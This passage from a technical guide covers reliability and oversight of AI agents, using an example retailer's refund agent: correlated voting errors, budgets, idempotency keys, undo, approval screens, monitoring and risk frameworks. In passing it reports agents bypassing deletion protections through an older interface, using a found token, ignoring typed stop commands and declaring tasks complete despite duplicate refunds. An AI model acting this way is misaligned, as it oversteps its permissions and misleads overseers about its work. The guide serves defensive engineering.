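In MAKER's run, errors in separate votes were not entirely independent. When the researchers counted every answer they could decipher, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would explain. MAKER removed some of these shared errors by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt also supplied a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry it out. Meyerson and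 colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle too, and they leave open how many real tasks split into steps this simple.

*The Six Sigma Agent* applies voting to processing financial documents, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. The system uses cheap models that are each wrong 5% of the time. It collects five answers from different companies' models, and up to thirteen if the answers disagree. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, but they appear to have calculated this rate rather than counted mistakes. According to the paper's appendix, the error figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". For thirteen votes, however, the formula gives about one error per million. The figure of 3.4 is the target in Six Sigma, the manufacturing method the system is named after.

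That formula assumes independent errors, but Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families' errors at about 0.08. At that correlation, their bound for correlated errors allows an error rate of about 0.4% (0.08 × 5%), or 4,000 errors per million. By their formula, eleven votes miss the target even if errors are independent, yet they conclude that eleven votes would meet it with a correlation of 0.99. With thirteen votes, their bound meets the target only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.00005.

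Software engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million test cases on each. Multiple versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Language models share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on the same 160 questions, though some of these may be mistakes in the answer key. On one of the 160, they all chose the same wrong option, so a vote would not have caught the error. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. In one set of tests, a Google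 model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Other pairs of models overlap much less in their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from four pairs of models. In comparisons where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. Buying models from two companies does not guarantee independent votes, so a retailer that wants to use voting should measure how often its models fail together on its own cases.

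### Limits on time, steps and spending

Engineers who build distributed systems have long used limits to keep one fault from spreading. For example, a time limit on replies keeps a slow payment system from holding up a run indefinitely. When the limit expires, the harness should return "outcome unknown" to the model rather than "failed", since the payment may have gone through.

A step budget ends a run after, say, 20 tool calls, which stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing call. A spending budget limits how much an agent can pay out or spend on computing. The harness or the payment system must keep the count, including retries and any work passed to other agents. A budget shared by all runs also limits the damage from faults that affect every customer. If refunds normally total $3,000 an hour and a fault makes every refund ten times too large, a limit of $6,000 an hour would stop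 refunds after about 12 minutes. A product recall could legitimately reach the same limit, so someone must be available to raise it.

A circuit breaker might block calls to the payment system after five failures in a row, wait a minute, and then let one trial call through. If that call succeeds, normal service resumes. All the agents need to share one breaker. In the earlier example, a hundred agents and their layers of retries sent 2,700 requests to a slow payment system. A shared breaker would have stopped most of those requests after roughly the first hundred, while breakers that count failures within one run would have reacted much later.

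The model also needs a clear message that the service is unavailable and the case should wait, since models often turn to a more powerful tool when a weaker one fails. A breaker that counts only technical errors will miss refunds of the wrong amount, so the retailer could add a second breaker that tracks results, such as the share of refunds that equal the whole order total.

Separate resource pools give each job its own share of connections, computing power and model usage. If the weekly claims agent gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own share, and the refund agent keeps running. The separation has to cover every shared resource. If both agents use one account with a model provider, the claims agent can still exhaust that account's usage limit.

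### Retrying without repeating the action

Idempotency keys let the harness safely repeat a refund request whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the request carries the key `A-1001-kettle-1` and the confirmation gets lost. When the harness resends the request with the same key, the payment system recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) interrupted agents at three different moments as they worked on simulated business systems. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four kinds of task that the researchers could interrupt at all three moments. It counts only attempts in which the agent succeeded when nothing went wrong.

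| When the fault occurs | Repeat the call | Repeat it with an idempotency key | Check first, then repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything has changed | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrives | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Keys made little difference here because none of the four systems recognised them. Only three of the twelve tasks in the test set involved a system that did. When the researchers made every system recognise keys, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97% and duplicates disappeared. A retailer should therefore check that its payment system recognises keys before relying on them.

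Checking first helps only if the agent can see the change and complete it. All the recoveries in the middle row came from a cloud deployment, where the agent found that the new version already existed and only had to redirect traffic to it. On the other tasks, either the agent couldn't see the half-finished change or something the change had left behind, such as a lock file, blocked the repair.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models to find out when checking before a retry is enough to prevent duplicate actions. If an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the leading models usually checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. If the first request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56%. For example, an agent checks the payment system, finds no refund and sends a second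 request, and then both requests go through. Li proves that checking cannot rule this out unless the agent knows how late a request can arrive. When every action accepted an idempotency key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on how well current models handle a lost confirmation, but in the simplest set-up Sah and colleagues tested, software repeated the failed call automatically, while Li's agents could first check whether the call had worked. Li also found that automatic retries beneath the agent cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. A harness should therefore retry automatically only with a key. The retailer cannot rely on the agent to report a double refund either, since Li's agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate.

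The harness should create the key, because the duplicates that remained in Li's test came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry. If the key includes the amount, a retry for $44 instead of $40 gets a new key and causes a second refund. If it includes only the order and the product, a customer who returns two cracked kettles from the same order gets only one refund, so the key has to number the items. Mansoor and colleagues include a time window in their key, so a retry just after the window closes could count as a new request.

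Long runs also need saved progress so that they can continue after a crash. The harness records each completed step in permanent storage and skips those steps when it resumes. If the crash comes after the refund is paid but before the harness has recorded it, the resumed run will request the refund again. The harness should therefore save the idempotency key before sending the request and reuse it after resuming. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, warns that restoring an old state can repeat an action or revive a permission that should have lapsed. For example, a supervisor's one-time approval for a large refund could become valid again.

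### Ways to reverse a change

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. Before an agent corrects prices in bulk, the harness could require a dry run and stop if the list contains more than ten products. The real run should use the same list, because the data may have changed in the meantime. A dry run should use a read-only credential in case the command does change data, as the Prisma comparison did.

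Staging collects an agent's changes and applies them together later. According to Abdelwahab, users of Railway's dashboard can see what each pending change would do and discard some before deploying the rest. He acknowledges that the PocketOS agent bypassed protections like this by calling an older interface directly. A safeguard has to cover every route to the data, so Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to that interface.

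The delay before a soft delete becomes permanent has to be longer than the company takes to notice a mistake. Two days is probably enough for a live database, because customers complain within minutes. If an agent deletes the record of a customer who orders once a year, the mistake may go unnoticed for months. The agent's credential also must not allow the agent to shorten the delay or permanently delete the data before the delay ends.

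Versioning keeps the old value whenever a program writes a new one. If an agent sets the kettle's price to $100, staff can restore $40 without touching any other price. Restoring a backup usually returns the whole database to an earlier time and loses everything recorded since. But a backup that the agent cannot reach can survive the loss of the database itself. The retailer should store backups under a separate account whose credentials no agent or shared script holds, and regularly practise restoring them.

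Some actions can't be undone, so the company has to take a compensating action that makes up for their effects. The retailer would need one, for example, if it discovered its $60 overpayment after all four agents had finished.

| Action | Compensating action | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded a $100 loss on the kettle | Add a correcting entry | Any report that already used the figure |
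| Paid the customer $100 | Ask her to return $60 | She may refuse |
| Emailed her about the refund | Send a correction | She has read the first email |
| Billed the manufacturer $100 | Cancel the bill and send a new one | The manufacturer may trust the next bill less |

Database engineers call a sequence of steps with prepared compensations a saga. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. *Always-On Agents* describes a 2025 system by Chang and Geng that uses sagas for teams of agents and has separate agents validate the work. Compensation does not erase the original error, and Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. It is therefore better to put the hardest-to-reverse steps last. The refund agent should arrange the return and check the amount before it pays, and email the customer only after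 the payment system confirms the refund.

### Experiments with agents that can undo

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents complete more work if they can return to an earlier point. Before each of the model's decisions, the software saves the text in the model's input and the files in its workspace. An agent that is making no progress can choose an earlier point. The software restores the text and files from that point and adds the agent's summary of the failed attempt.

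On 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with undo and 62.2% without it. In a separate test on 50 runs that had got stuck, undo rescued 30%, while simply continuing the same runs from the same points rescued 8%.

In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six intentionally malformed test files. An agent without undo tried to recreate the files but got their contents wrong. Restarting from the beginning restored the files but discarded the repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The agent with undo returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and used the right setting.

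Partial undo was sometimes worse than none. When the software restored the model's text but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, from 62.2% without undo. The model's input then described a workspace that no longer existed. Restoring the files but not the text gave a success rate of 65.9%. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that notes from a failed attempt can also become out of date once the software restores an earlier state. A retailer that restores its order database should also clear or correct the agent's saved notes.

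These results come from favourable conditions, because the test told the agent after each failed attempt which requirement it had missed. A refund agent that pays the wrong amount usually gets no such feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks from other researchers, undo raised the success rate by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that always rolled back after a deliberately introduced failure reached 101 of 111 goals. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace and cannot undo a network request or a call to another company's service. For those, the 0% to 26% recovery rates for half-finished changes in *UndoBench* are a better guide.

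### Damage that remains

Undoing an error depends on someone noticing it in time. If a check relies on the intake agent's summary, or misses the same kinds of errors as the agent, the deadline for reversing the mistake may pass before anyone notices the mistake.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage, for example if a step budget runs out after the refund agent has arranged the return but before it has issued the refund. When all the changes are in one database, a transaction can prevent this by applying either all of them or none, but it cannot cover both the order database and an outside payment system. The harness should therefore stop runs only at points where the records agree, and keep a few steps in reserve for finishing or reversing the current action. If it has to stop a run at any other point, it should pass the case to a person with a list of what the agent has and hasn't done.

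Disclosure is the hardest effect to reverse. If the agent emails one customer's address and order history to another, restoring a backup does not help. The retailer can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it cannot make her forget what she read. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would give an automated check or an employee time to cancel the message.

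## Human approval and monitoring

A company can ask a person to approve an agent's action before it happens, or to monitor the results afterwards. An approver can prevent harm but often has only a few seconds to judge a request, usually after seeing many harmless ones in a row. Someone who monitors results sees more of what happened, but by then the agent may already have made a payment it shouldn't have.

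### Holding an action until someone approves it

To enforce approval, the harness intercepts a tool call before it runs. Suppose the retailer lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval and sends larger requests to a supervisor. When the model outputs a $440 refund, the harness stores the call, pauses the run and shows the supervisor the request. If she approves, the harness sends the stored call. If she refuses or doesn't answer within an hour, the harness returns a refusal to the model. The agent must have no other way to make the payment, so its credential should only allow refunds of up to $100, and only the approval service should hold the credential for larger ones.

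*Approve What, Exactly?* describes a system that ties each approval to an exact effect. For the retailer, that would mean a single payment of a specific amount on a specific order. If the harness had the model issue the call again after the approval, the amount could change. The harness should also repeat the policy check just before paying, because a colleague may have refunded the order while the request was waiting for approval.

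Automated reviewers commonly treat a user's request as permission for more than it covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examined dangerous actions that the company's filter had missed. In most cases, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

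The approver also needs to see what will happen. A summary written by the model might read "refund for cracked kettle, as discussed", which gives the supervisor no reason to object. The harness can build the request from the tool call and the retailer's own records instead:

```
Pay:              $440.00 to the card used for the order
Order:            A-1001, belongs to this customer
Item named:       kettle, price paid $40.00
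Earlier refunds:  none
Can be undone:    only if the customer returns the money
```

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested language models as approvers and found that an agent's justification could sway them. Showing them a display built from the action's effect largely removed that influence, even when the agent's text was still visible. Human approvers may respond differently. Anthropic's filter never receives the agent's messages, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision.

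Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those reports the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and a few had both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

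Some requests look harmless unless the approver can see the agent's earlier actions. An $88 refund may be reasonable, but not if it is the fifth on one order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links an agent's earlier actions to their cumulative effect.

### Choosing which actions wait

If the retailer's staff spent one minute checking each of 10,000 daily cases, the work would take 167 hours, or about 21 full shifts. If only 1% of cases waited for approval, one supervisor could spend nearly five minutes on each.

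*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task and recommends placing human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The retailer might hold refunds above $100, permanent deletions, and any email to more than 50 customers for approval, while the agent could look up orders and draft replies without it. Making an action reversible can also remove the need for prior approval. If deleted records remain recoverable for 90 days, staff can review a list of deletions once a week instead of approving each one.

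Few actions may need to wait for human approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These are rough estimates, because a model classified each call in isolation, without information about the customer's wider system. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. A reversible action can still be costly. The retailer can correct a wrong price in a minute, but it may already have sold 300 kettles at that price.

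The Singapore Consensus also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This makes sense for frequent, minor errors, but a good record, like a clean test record, is weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare and severe ones.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it put the share at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these figures alone don't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, though they may have disliked the approach rather than seen a danger.

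In a more direct test by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

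A person checking whatever the filter allowed would have added little. The filter missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those.

Anthropic published these results to support making the filter its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and an engineer looking at her company's live database would probably take more care. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the results if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows what is at stake.

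Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules in effect allow any code. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 study participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The software tested in that study limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version gave unrestricted use of the tool. A retailer could likewise let a supervisor approve all refunds for one recalled kettle, up to its price, until Friday.

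Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The interruptions suggest that experienced users keep watching, but not that they intervene in time. A programmer can usually undo an edit after interrupting, but a supervisor who interrupts the refund agent after a payment can only prevent further payments.

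Agents can also pause to ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This usefully supplements approval, but a retailer shouldn't use it to decide which refunds to check, because in the Princeton tests the most accurate agent's confidence was barely related to whether it succeeded.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves. It can lead someone to act on a wrong suggestion, as the Amazon engineer did with advice from an outdated wiki, or to overlook a problem because no alarm went off.

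### When agents produce work faster than people can check it

Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

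| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and approved twice as many without comment.

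The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages, and that one company with unlimited AI budgets isn't typical. They also cite older automation research that found people come to rely too much on a system when they cannot keep up with it. The peer review that Amazon added after the Cost Explorer outage also depends on reviewers' limited attention.

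He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, as well as for output. Companies should decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human approval, and track what nobody reviews. For the retailer, this means working out how many requests a supervisor can examine properly in a day before it gives the agent more work. Requests beyond that number should wait or go to another trained person, because approving them automatically would remove the control on the busiest days.

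### What companies and developers do in practice

Teams often limit what their deployed agents can do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people responsible for 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among those who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Some interviewed teams gave agents read-only access, so an agent could report a fault but an engineer had to fix it. Agents that served outside customers often followed fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps.

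In the same survey, 74% relied on people to judge whether the agent's output was correct, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 respondents answered that question. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge combined it with human review. Some sent low-confidence answers to an expert and checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which can reveal errors that the judging model consistently misses.

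*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later survey of software practitioners who use AI assistants, found looser supervision. Of the respondents, who could evidently choose more than one answer, 52.3% said they checked the result after the agent had finished, 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because Pan and colleagues asked about systems that teams had built and deployed, while the later survey covered individuals' own habits. Both also rely on self-reports. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings, and that most experiments use artificial checking tasks.

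### Monitoring what the agent has done

Monitoring starts with a record of each tool call. For a refund, the record should include the time, the run, the customer, the model and prompt versions, the arguments, the policy check's decision and the payment system's reply. If a supervisor approved the refund, the record should also include their name and exactly what their screen displayed. The harness should write these records to a log that the agent has no permission to change, and should save each request before sending it so the record survives a crash.

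Ordinary monitoring measures whether a service is running and how quickly it answers. A refund agent may do well on both measures while refunding $440 for every $40 kettle. The retailer therefore also needs to measure outcomes, such as the share of refunds that exceed the item's price, the share of customers who write again within three days, and the number of supplier claims that manufacturers reject. These measures compare the agent's work with information from outside the agent.

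Alarms on these measures can overwhelm staff. Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount in 50 of 10,000 daily cases, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 140 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 cases, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every fault. An exact rule, such as "refund exceeds item price", is much less likely to produce so many false alarms.

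Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, by contributors from companies, universities and civil society, recommends matching failure detection to the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent's design allows, for example through lasting memory or a free choice of tools. High-stakes and irreversible actions need automated checks that can halt the agent or call in a person while the agent is still working. According to the report, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is a good reason not to apply the strictest form everywhere. The table applies the first two factors to the retailer.

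| Action | Stakes | Can staff reverse it? | Suitable detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for a clerk | Low | Yes, until the clerk sends it | A weekly sample |
| Refund up to $100 | Low for one refund, high for thousands | Only if the customer agrees | A price check before payment and a running total with an alarm |
| Change a product's price | High | The price, but not the sales made at it | A comparison with the old price before the change appears |
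| Soft-delete a customer's record | High | Yes, until the delay ends | A daily list that a named employee reads |
| Email customers' details to a supplier | High | No | Approval before sending |

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. The stop mechanism should sit outside the model, because agents can ignore a typed instruction to stop, as users have seen. For example, a switch at the retailer's gateway could block every call that changes data but still allow lookups, and a second step could revoke the agent's credentials. Some stops can be automatic. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user after the filter blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

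The retailer also needs to name a person to respond to alarms, along with a deputy, and let both stop the agent without asking permission. If a fault affects one refund in 20 and the 10,000 daily cases arrive evenly, the agent issues about 21 wrong refunds an hour. If an alarm goes off at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., the agent would issue nearly 190 wrong refunds in that time.

### Silent failures in one live system

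Automated indicators can still look normal during a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such silent failures in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends summaries and replies through WhatsApp and Discord. All 22 date from eight weeks between April and June 2026. The system had 4,286 automated software tests and 827 other checks on its configuration and behaviour, which Wu calls governance checks. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

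Wu sorts them by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A monitoring script crashed on unusual characters and stayed off for seven days |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hid the error or removed its cause | 5 | An alert reported a "bad gateway" when a model provider's free quota had run out |
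| A model turned the error into believable text | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The surrounding software reserved that file for a mode in which the model answers with a short code if nothing needs attention. The messaging gateway removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies. Each component was working as designed.

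The 60-day failure affected backups to an external disk. The operating system was denying scheduled jobs access to the disk and also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A monitoring tool therefore needs to distinguish an empty result from denied access.

Wu calls failures involving believable false text "fail-plausible". In one case, a nightly job was collecting material from about 290 notes. A malformed character cut short a request to a model, and the server returned an error. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the same output channel as the results, so another program saved it as data. A second model, asked to find patterns in that data, received a collection of error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) The system sent the analysis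 to the user in a routine digest. The most important repair changed three characters to send error messages to a separate channel.

The retailer's agent could fail in the same way. If the order lookup returned an error page and the harness passed it on as an order record, the agent might send the customer a message that her parcel had arrived on Tuesday and her refund was on its way. The harness should label failed lookups as failures and stop if required fields are missing.

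A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the silent failures, often because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such reviews do not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to oversee agents while the agents are working. Wu's figures are compatible with that argument because they include only the failures that somebody eventually found, some after weeks.

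Wu also audited the first 15 incidents to see what the governance checks had contributed. The checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they covered nothing related to the fault. In 13 of the 15 cases (87%), checks added afterwards blocked at least half of the failures of the same kind. Wu concludes that such audits are good at preventing repeats but poor at predicting new faults.

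The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems. A failure the checks prevented would not have become an incident, so the audit was unlikely to find many successes. The 87% is a judgement about whether the new checks cover the old fault, not a count of later faults they stopped.

The study is also limited to one system on one computer, and no independent reviewer checked how the incidents were classified. Wu classified them with an AI assistant, Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper. Wu says that the frequencies may not apply elsewhere and that an unusually attentive operator may explain the 70%. The individual mechanisms are better evidence than the percentages because the incident reports and code are public, and an engineer can check whether another system has the same weakness.

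Alarms can also fail. During one outage of the messaging gateway, three separate alarms failed, one of them because a night-time filter suppressed urgent messages too. Wu now sends gateway alarms through a channel that does not depend on the gateway. Wu also found that 67 checks had passed every time for months because they were running empty code. Wu discovered this when a deliberate fault did not set off a new check. The retailer can test its own alarms by regularly entering a wrong refund in a test account and confirming that the alarm reaches the person on duty.

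### What a useful postmortem records

A postmortem is a written analysis of an incident, meant to help a company prevent another. Wu's postmortems begin with a timeline and a diagram of how the fault led to what the user saw. They then separate the trigger, which started the failure, from the amplifier, which spread it, and the concealer, which hid it. Wu also asks why the failure happened at that moment, since a weakness may have existed for months before something exposed it, and records how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

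Four agents handled the $100 refund on a $40 kettle. If the manufacturer queried the bill 12 days later, the retailer could apply this method to the refund.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect | A $60 overpayment, a wrong entry in the accounts and a wrong bill |
| Trigger | The intake agent took the order total for the kettle's price |
| Amplifier | The other agents received the summary without the order record |
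| Concealer | The refund, accounts and bill all showed $100, so comparing them revealed nothing |
| Silent for | 12 days |
| Noticed by | An employee of the manufacturer |
| Missing barrier | A policy check that caps a refund at the item's price |
| Proof of repair | The same summary, sent again in a test, produces a refusal |

Repairing only the trigger leaves the retailer exposed to the next misreading. In Wu's records, every fault that came back had first been repaired in only a single instance. Two days after a missing line of code was repaired in one program, the same omission appeared in eight others. None of the faults that Wu had set up automatic scans to find across the whole system had recurred by the end of the study. However, adding checks can also cause problems. A tool that Wu built to keep the job schedule correct repeatedly created duplicate entries, so the audits now read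 the system without changing it.

Investigators tend to stop at the immediate trigger once they have labelled an incident "user error" or "AI error". Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to misconfigured access controls, "not AI", while the AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists the cause as "AI". With either label, investigators still have to determine what limit should have prevented an engineer's tool from deleting a live environment.

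Suppose a supervisor approves a $440 refund for a $40 kettle. If the retailer classifies the mistake as an AI error, it will probably add a line to the system prompt, and if it classifies the mistake as a user error, it will probably send the supervisor for training. If the postmortem instead records that the payment system accepts refunds above the item's price, an engineer can change that behavior and test the fix.

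## Risk frameworks and how they are applied to agents

Risk frameworks are procedures for finding missing limits before an error reaches a customer or supplier, rather than in a postmortem. A company that follows one lists what could go wrong, ranks the hazards, gives each an owner and collects evidence that its controls work. The retailer already has a refund cap and a narrow credential, but it may have no record of why the cap is $100 or who checks that the gateway still enforces it after an update. It may also never have considered what happens if a customer gets her money back from both the agent and her bank.

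Management frameworks describe how a company should organise risk management, and threat catalogues list hazards to look for. The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this work.

### Management frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, applies to any kind of AI, and groups risk management activities into four functions.

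| Function | What the company does | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Names the person who can stop the agent |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and what could go wrong | Lists every tool, credential and source of data |
| Measure | Tests for the risks and tracks them | Counts wrong refunds and runs regression cases |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat, and treats them | Caps refunds at the item's price, or removes the refund tool |

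The functions describe results, and the company chooses the technical means. The retailer could work through all four and still rely on the system prompt to limit refunds, provided it had measured how often the prompt fails and accepted the losses.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. The organisation has to assess its risks, choose controls, compare them with the standard's reference list, and justify leaving out any control on that list. Outside auditors can certify the management system, so customers can ask for a certificate in a contract. But the certificate doesn't cover the agent itself. An auditor might confirm that a retailer reviews its credentials every quarter but not test whether its refund agent's credential can delete a database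 table.

Singapore wrote its framework specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement from January, describes it as the first in the world to give companies a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the version Singapore's media and communications regulator published in May, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, add technical controls, and prepare users to supervise the agent.

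IMDA separates an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. The refund agent has a small action-space because it has only two tools, but it has a lot of autonomy if no one approves its refunds. Princeton University similarly distinguishes agents whose work a person reviews before it takes effect from agents whose output is the final action, which need to be much more reliable.

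The May revision also distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from controls in the prompt. To guard against automation bias, it suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. A supervisor who approves each order in three seconds is probably not opening it.

Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Princeton University cites the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about a refund. Other courts need not follow the small-claims tribunal's decision, but the retailer would be unwise to assume that it can avoid responsibility for promises its agent makes.

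### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST began a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative will probably produce voluntary guidance that may become a standard in practice.

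The work on identity has gone furthest. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* argues that most of the problems are old, such as people sharing passwords and developers leaving long-lived keys in configuration files. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, which is why Railway accepted the token that the PocketOS agent had found. The post recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens and mentions a protocol that ties a token to a secret key held by its rightful user. An agent that finds such a token in a file can't use it unless the secret key is stored there too.

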